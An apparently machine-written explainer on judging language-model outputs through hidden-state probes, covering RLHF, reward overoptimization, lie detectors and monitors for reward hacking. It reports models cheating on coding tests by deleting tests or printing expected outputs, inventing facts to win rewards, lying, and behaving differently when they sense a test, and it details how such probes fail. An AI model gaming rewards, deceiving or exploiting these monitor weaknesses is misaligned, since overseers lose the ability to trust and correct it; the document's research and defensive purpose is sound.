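# Judging a language model's outputs by its hidden states

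## Policies, hidden states and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which users never see. Developers train these models partly by scoring their answers, normally based on the text. Some researchers also read the hidden states to judge whether an answer is sound, and some then train the model on what they read. To follow this work, readers need to know how a network computes its hidden states and how a score changes the network.

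### From text to vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns every token of the prompt and the response into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions into a token's vector. Further arithmetic transforms the result, and the layer adds the output to the vector it received. In a model that writes from left to right, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

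A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. Its length depends on the model's design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the hidden states contain about 131,000 numbers per token, or more than 65 million for a 500-token answer.

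In symbols,

h = f(x, y, θ)

where x is the prompt, y the response and θ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chance plays no part in f. It enters only when the software draws tokens, and the drawn tokens already belong to y. Anyone who feeds a finished answer back through the same weights therefore recovers, up to rounding, the hidden states that arose while the model was writing it.

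The formula also shows that the same text yields different hidden states when the weights change. With frozen weights, h depends only on the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate tasks, relies on this. A frozen copy of the model reads each task, and the reward is computed from the copy's activations. The model in training can't shift those activations by changing its own weights, so it can raise its reward only by writing different tasks.

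In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The same network produces the hidden states, so any training step that changes what the policy writes can also change how it represents a text.

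### Training on human feedback

The standard way to train a policy on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors, using three steps that most later work follows.

InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So in the second step, contractors ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. In the third step, the policy was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels,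 with the reward model scoring its answers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually make it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's hidden state at the end of the response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) initialized its reward model in this form, using the policy's final layer. An ordinary reward model therefore bases its score on hidden states, but it computes these itself from the text and has no access to the policy's hidden states as training goes on.

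The contractors supply choices and the reward model must output scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, which means people should prefer the first answer in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73 because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

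Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the answer with score 2 and 1.31 if they chose the other, so a less probable choice changes the weights more.

The third step turns scores into changes in the policy. In one common variant, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average of the others. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant as a baseline. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best is 1.33 above the average of the others, the middle two are equal to it, and the worst is 1.33 below. The algorithm then raises the probability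 of the best answer and lowers that of the worst, while the middle two don't affect the update. Over many thousands of answers, these small changes make the policy write more of what the reward model scores highly.

Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so developers add a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). They keep a copy of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and subtract a cost from the reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the usual form:

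reward = r(x, y) − β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

The average of the bracketed term over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a response loses 0.15 points if the policy is twenty times as likely to write it as the reference model is. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, is to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid.

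The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it doesn't correct mistaken scores. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by about 7.4, whether the response is really a point better or the reward model overrates it by a point.

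### When the score stops tracking quality

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what people want. It learns from a particular set of answers, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why this is a greater problem as training goes on. The reward model is trained on pairs of answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. No reward model of practical size can represent human judgement exactly, so it will make some errors, and these are concentrated on answers that are rare in its training data. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, it begins to write those rare answers. Collecting more comparisons from the original policy does not help, since even unlimited data would produce the best fit for that policy's answers rather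 than for the ones the policy now writes.

Reinforcement learning also skews the errors toward overrating. It favors outputs with high scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from an overrated one. Huang and colleagues list length, markdown formatting, certain phrases and emojis as patterns that policies commonly exploit.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a call centre that pays its staff for every call they close will find that some hang up on callers with difficult problems. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. For example, pupils who practise on old exam papers learn the subject in the first weeks, and their marks go up. Some months later their marks are still rising, but they are mostly learning the examiner's habits and know no more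 of the subject than they did after those first weeks.

The same curve appears in language models when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimising against the reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Human labels are too expensive for mapping such a curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, one of their methods, the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. The gold score under this method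 followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. This curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but the curve had a slightly different shape.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the tradeoff. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

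The direct remedy is to ask people for new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still came from the earlier, supervised models. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model without new labels. They reweighted the old comparisons so that answers the current policy had become more likely to write counted for more. On a summarisation task with a model of one billion parameters, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

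The better reward model accounts for only part of that gain, because the method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to a more recent policy. In a separate single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The complete method reached 71.7%.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could reach. The gain grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from about 2.5 to about 3.6 as the data increases five hundredfold. They also used a gold model in place of people, and they selected among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the exact law may not carry over to a full training run. If it roughly does, buying more comparisons is an expensive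 way to postpone overoptimization, and a different kind of evidence about each answer would be useful.

### What hidden states could add

Suppose a policy answers a history question with a fluent sentence that includes a date. The sentence can read the same whether training fixed that date firmly in the weights or the network assigned similar probabilities to several dates. A judge with only the text has to check the date or guess from the style. The hidden states come from the computation that produced the date, and they may differ between the two cases.

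The hidden states h add some information about θ to the x and y that a judge of the text already has. This is their only advantage. If nothing in the network's computation distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one, the hidden states contain no sign of the error.

Researchers usually read a hidden state with a probe, a small function that they fit to labelled examples so that its output indicates one property, such as whether a statement is false. The function is often just a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. The probe is separate from the network and does not change the network's weights.

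Researchers have used such readings in three ways. One is to flag or rank finished outputs. *Features as Rewards* (2026) ranks a model's answers by probe score and reports that this works much better than asking the same model, Gemma-3-12b-IT, to judge them in words.

Hidden-state judges can also reward outputs during training, and their low cost is a large part of the appeal. The same work estimates that using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. A probe can be very small by comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted one to the last token's hidden state in a model with 1.7 billion weights. On a set of science questions, the probe reached a macro-F1 score of 0.81 (where 1 is perfect) after 100 training questions and 0.83 after 1,000. The paper's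 reward for reinforcement learning uses the same probe design.

The remaining use of hidden states is as input to a reward model. Huang and colleagues feed the policy's last-layer states into the network that scores the policy's answers.

Flagging or ranking outputs doesn't change the policy's weights, but training on a reward does, and this also changes the hidden states the policy computes for any given text. A probe that reads the policy's own hidden states will then be scoring vectors from a different network than the one it was fitted to.

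## What hidden states reveal about an output and the policy that wrote it

### What the states can add to the text

The prompt, the response and the weights determine the hidden states, so a reader with all three and enough computing power could work out anything the states show about an answer's correctness. Reading the states can still save a lot of effort. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights that sometimes cheats on programming tests. A probe on the states that the model computed while writing its code took 3.2 milliseconds. Feeding the finished code back through the model and reading the states from that second pass took 31.6 milliseconds and detected cheating slightly better.

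The states also carry information about the policy, such as whether it was guessing when it gave a date. Without access to the states, someone could learn this by asking the question many times. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from four models with seven or eight billion weights. They trained probes to predict the pattern of those 30 answers from the states behind a single answer. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

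This suggests that a judge using hidden states can detect when a policy is guessing much more easily than when it has firmly learned a falsehood.

### Factual errors

Many earlier probes for factual errors read the state at the last token of the response. If a response names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city, that token comes well after "Hartford", the word that makes the answer right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues had a language model find the exact answer within each response, and they read the state there. The table gives their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes.

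| Model and task | Output probabilities (best variant) | Asking the model (best variant) | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
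| Llama3-8b-instruct, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, maths | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer does best in every row, but its lead over the output probabilities varies from 0.33 on WinoBias to 0.04 on trivia. The comparison favors the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question. Some of its lead may therefore come from the labels. A probe can use them to learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, and a classifier trained on the text might learn that too.

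Probes on the hidden states at the end of the question give some support to this worry. They reached 0.72 to 0.82 on the same tasks, before the model had started its answer. A score from these probes mostly measures how hard the question is for the model, and it is the same for every answer to that question. It would therefore contribute nothing to the update in the reinforcement learning variant that compares each answer with the average of the others.

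Telling apart several answers to the same question is a fairer test for a judge of outputs. Orgad and colleagues let the probe choose among the 30 sampled answers, and accuracy rose on trivia, WinoBias and maths. The gain was minimal on trivia questions the model mostly got right. It was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer, or where its answers were split between a right one and a wrong one. So the probe measures more than the difficulty of the question, although it can only help when a correct answer is among the samples.

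The same probes did much worse on new tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general representation of truth, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success and the probes usually did little better than the output probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A developer who trains a probe on trivia therefore has little reason to trust it on maths.

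These experiments use questions with one short answer. In longer texts, a judge must also find the claims, so *Features as Rewards* trains one probe to locate them and another to classify each as supported or hallucinated, which here means made up or wrong. The researchers collected long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT to factual questions in fields such as biology, law and history, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable claims and look them up on the web. They found the probes well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the claims with a score of 0.7, for example, should be hallucinations. Calibration matters if the score is used as a reward, because training then depends on the size of the score as well as the ranking.

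Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the length of that chain can help a judge predict whether the answer is wrong. *BARREL* (2025) counted the tokens that five models produced on multiple-choice questions and found that all five wrote more when they answered incorrectly. QwQ-32B wrote 136.5% more. A probe that reads the hidden state just before the final answer could therefore score well by detecting how long the model has been writing. Counting tokens doesn't require access to hidden states, so the probe has to predict errors better than the token count does to show that the states add information.

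### Lies

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A lie detector therefore has to establish what the policy believes as well as what is true, and hidden states should have an advantage in establishing the policy's beliefs. Examples of lies are hard to collect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the standard method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used for their deception probes in 2025. The researcher has the model produce the same statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Because the instructions differ, a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the deception.

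*Rift* (2026) shows how misleading the scores can be. It trained a probe on honest and false answers about geography from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The probe then separated lies from honest answers in science and history without error, but each subject had only 12 facts. More importantly, every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while every honest answer followed a short direct question. Searching the prompts for the word "game" would have separated the answers just as well, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts.

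Larger tests show that probes can fail when the situation changes. *The Geometry of Lies* describes Liars' Bench as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models wrote themselves. One dataset uses questions about hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on instruction pairs failed to detect the lies there, and so did one that read the model's state after it was asked whether it had just deceived the user. A probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded, so the states did differ between lies and honest answers, and the other two probes used the wrong directions. Probes can even fall below chance on new data, which means they tend to rate lies as more honest than truthful responses.

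*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of the causes. The researchers asked three models with 27 to 70 billion weights to play people who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the regime in Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, half from these personas and half from the ordinary assistant. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition because a falsehood misinforms the user even when the model is playing a role, though one could also say that an actor who speaks his lines is not lying.

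In the simplest version of the test, a probe can succeed by detecting which persona the prompt requested. Another version removes this cue by placing both the true and the false response after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight probes tested, all from earlier work, failed this version.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes a false answer more likely. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, truth conflicts with obedience. The prompt requires the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one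 test. They had learned to detect likelihood, the character's belief or compliance, which had matched honesty in their training data.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated truth from falsehood best overall. These results are encouraging, but the same researchers built both the probe and the tests, and the added examples target one of the failures they had found. Misleading cues that nobody has thought to test may still fool the probe.

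### Reward hacking while it happens

Cheating on programming tests is easier to study because researchers can check the files. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to three turns to solve each problem and told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The model could rewrite the tests in one version of the experiment and only read them in the other. Another model, GPT-5.4, examined the final files and labelled attempts in which the code cheated, for example by deleting a test or printing the expected output without computing it. The researchers trained the detectors on 375 problems and tested them on 315 new ones. They calculated AUROC separately within each problem, so a detector could not score higher by recognising problems that make cheating more likely.

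The best single readout of the generation states reached 0.987, only slightly above the 0.985 reached by a simple check of the files. That check used 22 features, such as how many test cases had disappeared and whether the code contained the tests' inputs or outputs. Combining several state readouts with the file features reached 0.997, which means about 3 in 1,000 pairs were ranked wrongly, compared with 15 for the file features alone.

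The hidden states helped most when cheating left less evidence in the files. They scored 0.997 against 0.973 for the file features when the model could only read the tests, but 0.981 against 0.991 when it could rewrite them.

A hidden-state monitor can also start before the file is complete. The best readout had an AUROC of 0.794 a tenth of the way through the model's last turn and 0.917 halfway through. However, the researchers measured these points relative to the end of the turn, not to when the cheating began, so an early score could reflect a shortcut the model had already written in that turn or a previous one.

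The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of states. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on successful cheating, failed attempts counted as negative examples. On problems with editable tests, these detectors ranked attempts at cheating with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65. A developer who used such a detector as a reward would risk teaching the model that failed attempts at cheating are acceptable.

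To check whether the probes had only learned to detect a model following an instruction to cheat, the researchers removed the permission from the prompt and ran the read-only version again. The model cheated in 37 of 4,000 attempts. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest attempts in the main test, the detectors based on hidden states caught 70% to 87% of the 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest ones. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but the detectors still worked after the prompt changed.

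Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, asked whether a general notion of taking shortcuts also covers cheating in code. They wrote pairs of everyday sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then scored texts by how far their hidden states lay along it. They also trained two models, with three and four billion weights, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

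They also tried directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, but in these models both tracked cheating less closely. The models cheated in only one way, by rewriting a test function, which anyone reading the code can see. The result shows that a direction can transfer from ordinary sentences to code, but not whether that direction would detect cheating that a reader of the code would miss.

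*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained its coding and medical chat probes on examples from the setting in which the researchers meant to use them. The examples came from the original model and from models from three training runs that had learned to hack, and the environment's own checker supplied the labels. The probes therefore don't have to generalise from sentences to code, but this approach requires a checker that can already detect the hack, which a developer facing an unknown exploit does not have.

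### Traits of the policy

Some scores computed from hidden states reflect the policy more than the individual answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three models with seven or eight billion weights, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to identify which version had produced a given hidden state, then applied it to new versions whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples, fairly steadily in Falcon and Llama and less steadily in Qwen.

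The classifier's labels record which version of the model wrote a text, not what the text does, so an honest sentence from the hacking version counts as hacking. The researchers compared the classifier's predictions with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for the versions trained on any hacking examples. Still, a reward based on such a classifier could penalise good answers because of which version wrote them.

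The signal also changed differently in each model during written reasoning. In Llama it was strongest early and then declined, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. A monitor that reads only the first hundred tokens might therefore work for Llama but miss the signal in Qwen.

Researchers have looked for character traits in the same way. A persona vector is a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. *Features as Rewards* lists traits among the properties that researchers have changed by intervening on hidden states. In all these methods, someone has to choose the trait beforehand.

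A method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in July 2026 does not. Wes Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They calculate how a small change in a hidden state at one layer would alter the network's final-layer states, at the same position and at every later one. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer. A hidden state h then yields a score for every token in the vocabulary:

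scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own final step from vectors to token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones that this state tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects.

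They tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It found "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code. Nobody had trained a probe for these properties. In its basic form, though, the lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and two models with planted faults are weak evidence of how often it would miss one that arose naturally.

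### Encoding, using and reporting

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that the hidden states encode a property, so that a probe can decode it. The second is that the model uses the property, so that changing the relevant part of the state changes the model's behavior. The third is that the model's answer would state the property if someone asked about it. Each claim requires a different experiment, and most of the results above concern only the first.

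Orgad and colleagues' experiment with 30 answers shows that a model can encode which answer is correct and still usually give a wrong one. *Features as Rewards* offers some possible reasons. The model may not treat the task as one that calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident invention, because checking facts takes a lot of work. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may be poorly connected to the part that writes the sentence. These are guesses, but the fix depends on which is right. If the problem is incentives, a reward based on the hidden states could fix it, whereas a missing connection might take much more training to build.

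To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property in the hidden states and check whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction in the hidden states with the rugby direction and left the rest unchanged, Claude answered "rugby".

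They then tested how much of a concept's representation matters for such reports. For each of many concepts, they recorded the hidden state after a request to talk about it and subtracted the average for other concepts, which is similar to how many researchers build a probe. They split the resulting vector into a part that the lens can express with 16 of its directions and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength had this effect in 5% of trials.

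A probe can therefore score well by reading parts of the state that have almost no influence on what the model reports. This may help in judging outputs, because the probe can pick up information that questioning the model would not reveal. But the researchers tested only the influence on reports, so these parts may well affect other things the model does.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can use a grammatical category without having its label available to report. They gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude chose an adjective, but the lens showed no sign of the label "adjective". When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the label appeared while Claude was reading the same passage. Claude respected the grammar in both cases, but whether the label became available to report depended on the question.

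There is also evidence that models use representations of more than grammar. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it had not before. Judging the model only by its original answers would therefore have overestimated its safety.

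*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes whether a model in training predicts that a given solution will earn a high proxy score. Here too, a model could encode the prediction without acting on it.

Studies often test whether a model can report what it encodes by asking it, and the result depends heavily on the task. Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to act as a monitor and detect cheating. When the tests were read-only, its AUROC was 0.995, almost the same as the 0.997 of the best single readout of the generation states. When the tests were editable, the model's AUROC fell to 0.672, but the readout's was still 0.981. This gap is hard to interpret because the readout was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts, while the model received only a prompt. To find out how much a model encodes but cannot report, one would have to train it to answer the question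 on those same labels and then compare it with the readout.

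## Building a readout and testing what it measures

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples in its training data, which may not be the property researchers want to measure. Some of the most important decisions therefore come before training, when researchers define the behavior and collect and label the outputs.

### Choosing and labelling the examples

The definition should describe what an output does as well as its subject. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a model has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request. If the bad examples are all harmful answers and the good ones are all ordinary chats, a probe can succeed by detecting harm anywhere in the conversation, and it will probably flag refusals too. Adding refusals to the good examples removes that shortcut.

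The cutoff used to label examples also affects what a probe learns. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies with a reward that gave extra weight to detail, and the model learned to pad them with invented facts. They count a biography as reward hacking if it makes at least 11 checkable claims and fewer than a fifth of them check out. A biography with 12 claims, nine of them false, narrowly misses this definition, so a probe trained on these labels will learn from it as an example of good behavior.

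The examples should come from the policy the probe will judge, because another model computes different hidden states and may behave differently in the same situation. Wong and colleagues kept 704 programming problems out of training. For their coding probe, they used the policy's answers to these problems from before and after it learned to cheat.

All the answers to one problem should go together into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising the problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) split their data more strictly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. No prompt appears in more than one part of their data, and every test set also differs in kind from the training set.

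A program can label code by running the real tests. Medical advice and biographies need a judge, so Wong and colleagues used other language models to label them and compared a sample of the labels with human judgements. People agreed with 96% of 50 labels on medical answers, and with 88.5% of the labels on 139 claims from 25 biographies. If the people were right, even a perfect detector of false claims would appear to be wrong about one in nine of these biography claims when scored against the labels.

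Some labelling errors are also systematic. The researchers gave the fact-checking model only about the first 2,000 tokens of each person's Wikipedia article and instructed it to reject any specific claim that this text did not support. A probe trained on such labels may learn to detect obscure claims, including true ones, although the researchers found that truncating the articles made little difference.

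### Layers, tokens and length

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they usually fit a probe at several layers and keep the best one. Wong and colleagues tried five of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B. Layer 22 was best for code, and layer 18 was best for medical advice and biographies. For the probes trained on each task's own outputs, they chose the layer using the same test examples they reported results on. This slightly inflates the results, especially for biographies, where the test set had only 93 examples.

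Scoring a whole response is harder because responses differ in length. The simplest readouts average the hidden states over the response or use only the last token's. Suppose a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers gives 5 at each of the ten tokens where a model cheats by rewriting a test, and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.5 in a response of 100 tokens and 0.05 in one of 1,000, although the cheating is the same. A probe on the last token avoids averaging, but it depends on how much information about the cheating remains in the hidden state when the response ends, which can also change with length. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found both kinds of probe highly sensitive to response length and easy to evade as responses grew longer during training, though they give no figures.

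They switched to a form of attention probe. An attention probe passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network, which produces a vector y, and then computes

score = Σ exp(q · y) (v · y) / Σ exp(q · y)

where the sums run over the tokens and training sets the vectors q and v. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what it contributes. The probe can therefore give most of the weight to the few tokens where the cheating happens.

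This is still an average, so in a long enough text the other tokens will outweigh the suspicious ones. Suppose q gives each of ten suspicious tokens about 148 times the weight of any other token. Those ten tokens then receive 60% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.15% in a text of a million. Wong and colleagues worked with responses of at most 1,536 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

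| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking the highest-scoring token solves the dilution problem, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10,000 scored above the threshold by chance, the probe would flag about 10% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 100,000. As a compromise, the windowed probe computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so one stray token has less influence. Training on long prompts worked about as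 well but cost 22 times as much.

### Choosing the readout

The difference of means is the simplest way to find a direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (2, 1) for bad outputs and (0, 0) for good ones. Subtracting the good average from the bad one gives the direction (2, 1). A new state's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The state (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The point midway between the two averages is (1, 0.5), which scores 2.5. If 2.5 is the threshold, the readout flags the new state as bad.

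A logistic probe is also a weighted sum, but training chooses the weights. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, and adjusts w and b until p is high for bad examples and low for good ones. It can take into account how the examples spread around their averages, which the difference of means ignores. The price is a greater risk of overfitting. With 4,096 numbers in each state and only 1,000 examples, some weighted sum will fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights.

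Attention probes have many more weights than linear probes and can learn more complicated patterns. Kramár and colleagues compared them with logistic regression on 12 public datasets, using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. The median AUROC was 0.975 for the attention probe and 0.944 for logistic regression. The logistic regression figure came from earlier work, and the linear probe they trained themselves reached only 0.814. They think this is because they had tuned the training settings for probes with at least ten times as many weights. The gap between the two linear results is about four times the gap between logistic regression and the attention probe, so a comparison between kinds of probe means little unless researchers tune each kind with equal care.

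Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The amount of one direction in a state can then serve as the score. Fel and colleagues used such a dictionary to find misleading cues in a classifier of chest X-rays without naming the cues beforehand. A developer who wants to detect a known behavior still needs labelled outputs to find the right dictionary entry and test it, and the dictionary may have no entry for that behavior. When good labels exist, a logistic probe is the natural place to start.

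### From a score to a flag

A logistic probe's output is between 0 and 1, unlike the score of 4 in the two-number example, but it may not match the actual probability that an output is bad. To check calibration, researchers group new outputs by score and compare each group's average score with its actual share of bad outputs. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, researchers can fit a correction on a separate set of labelled outputs.

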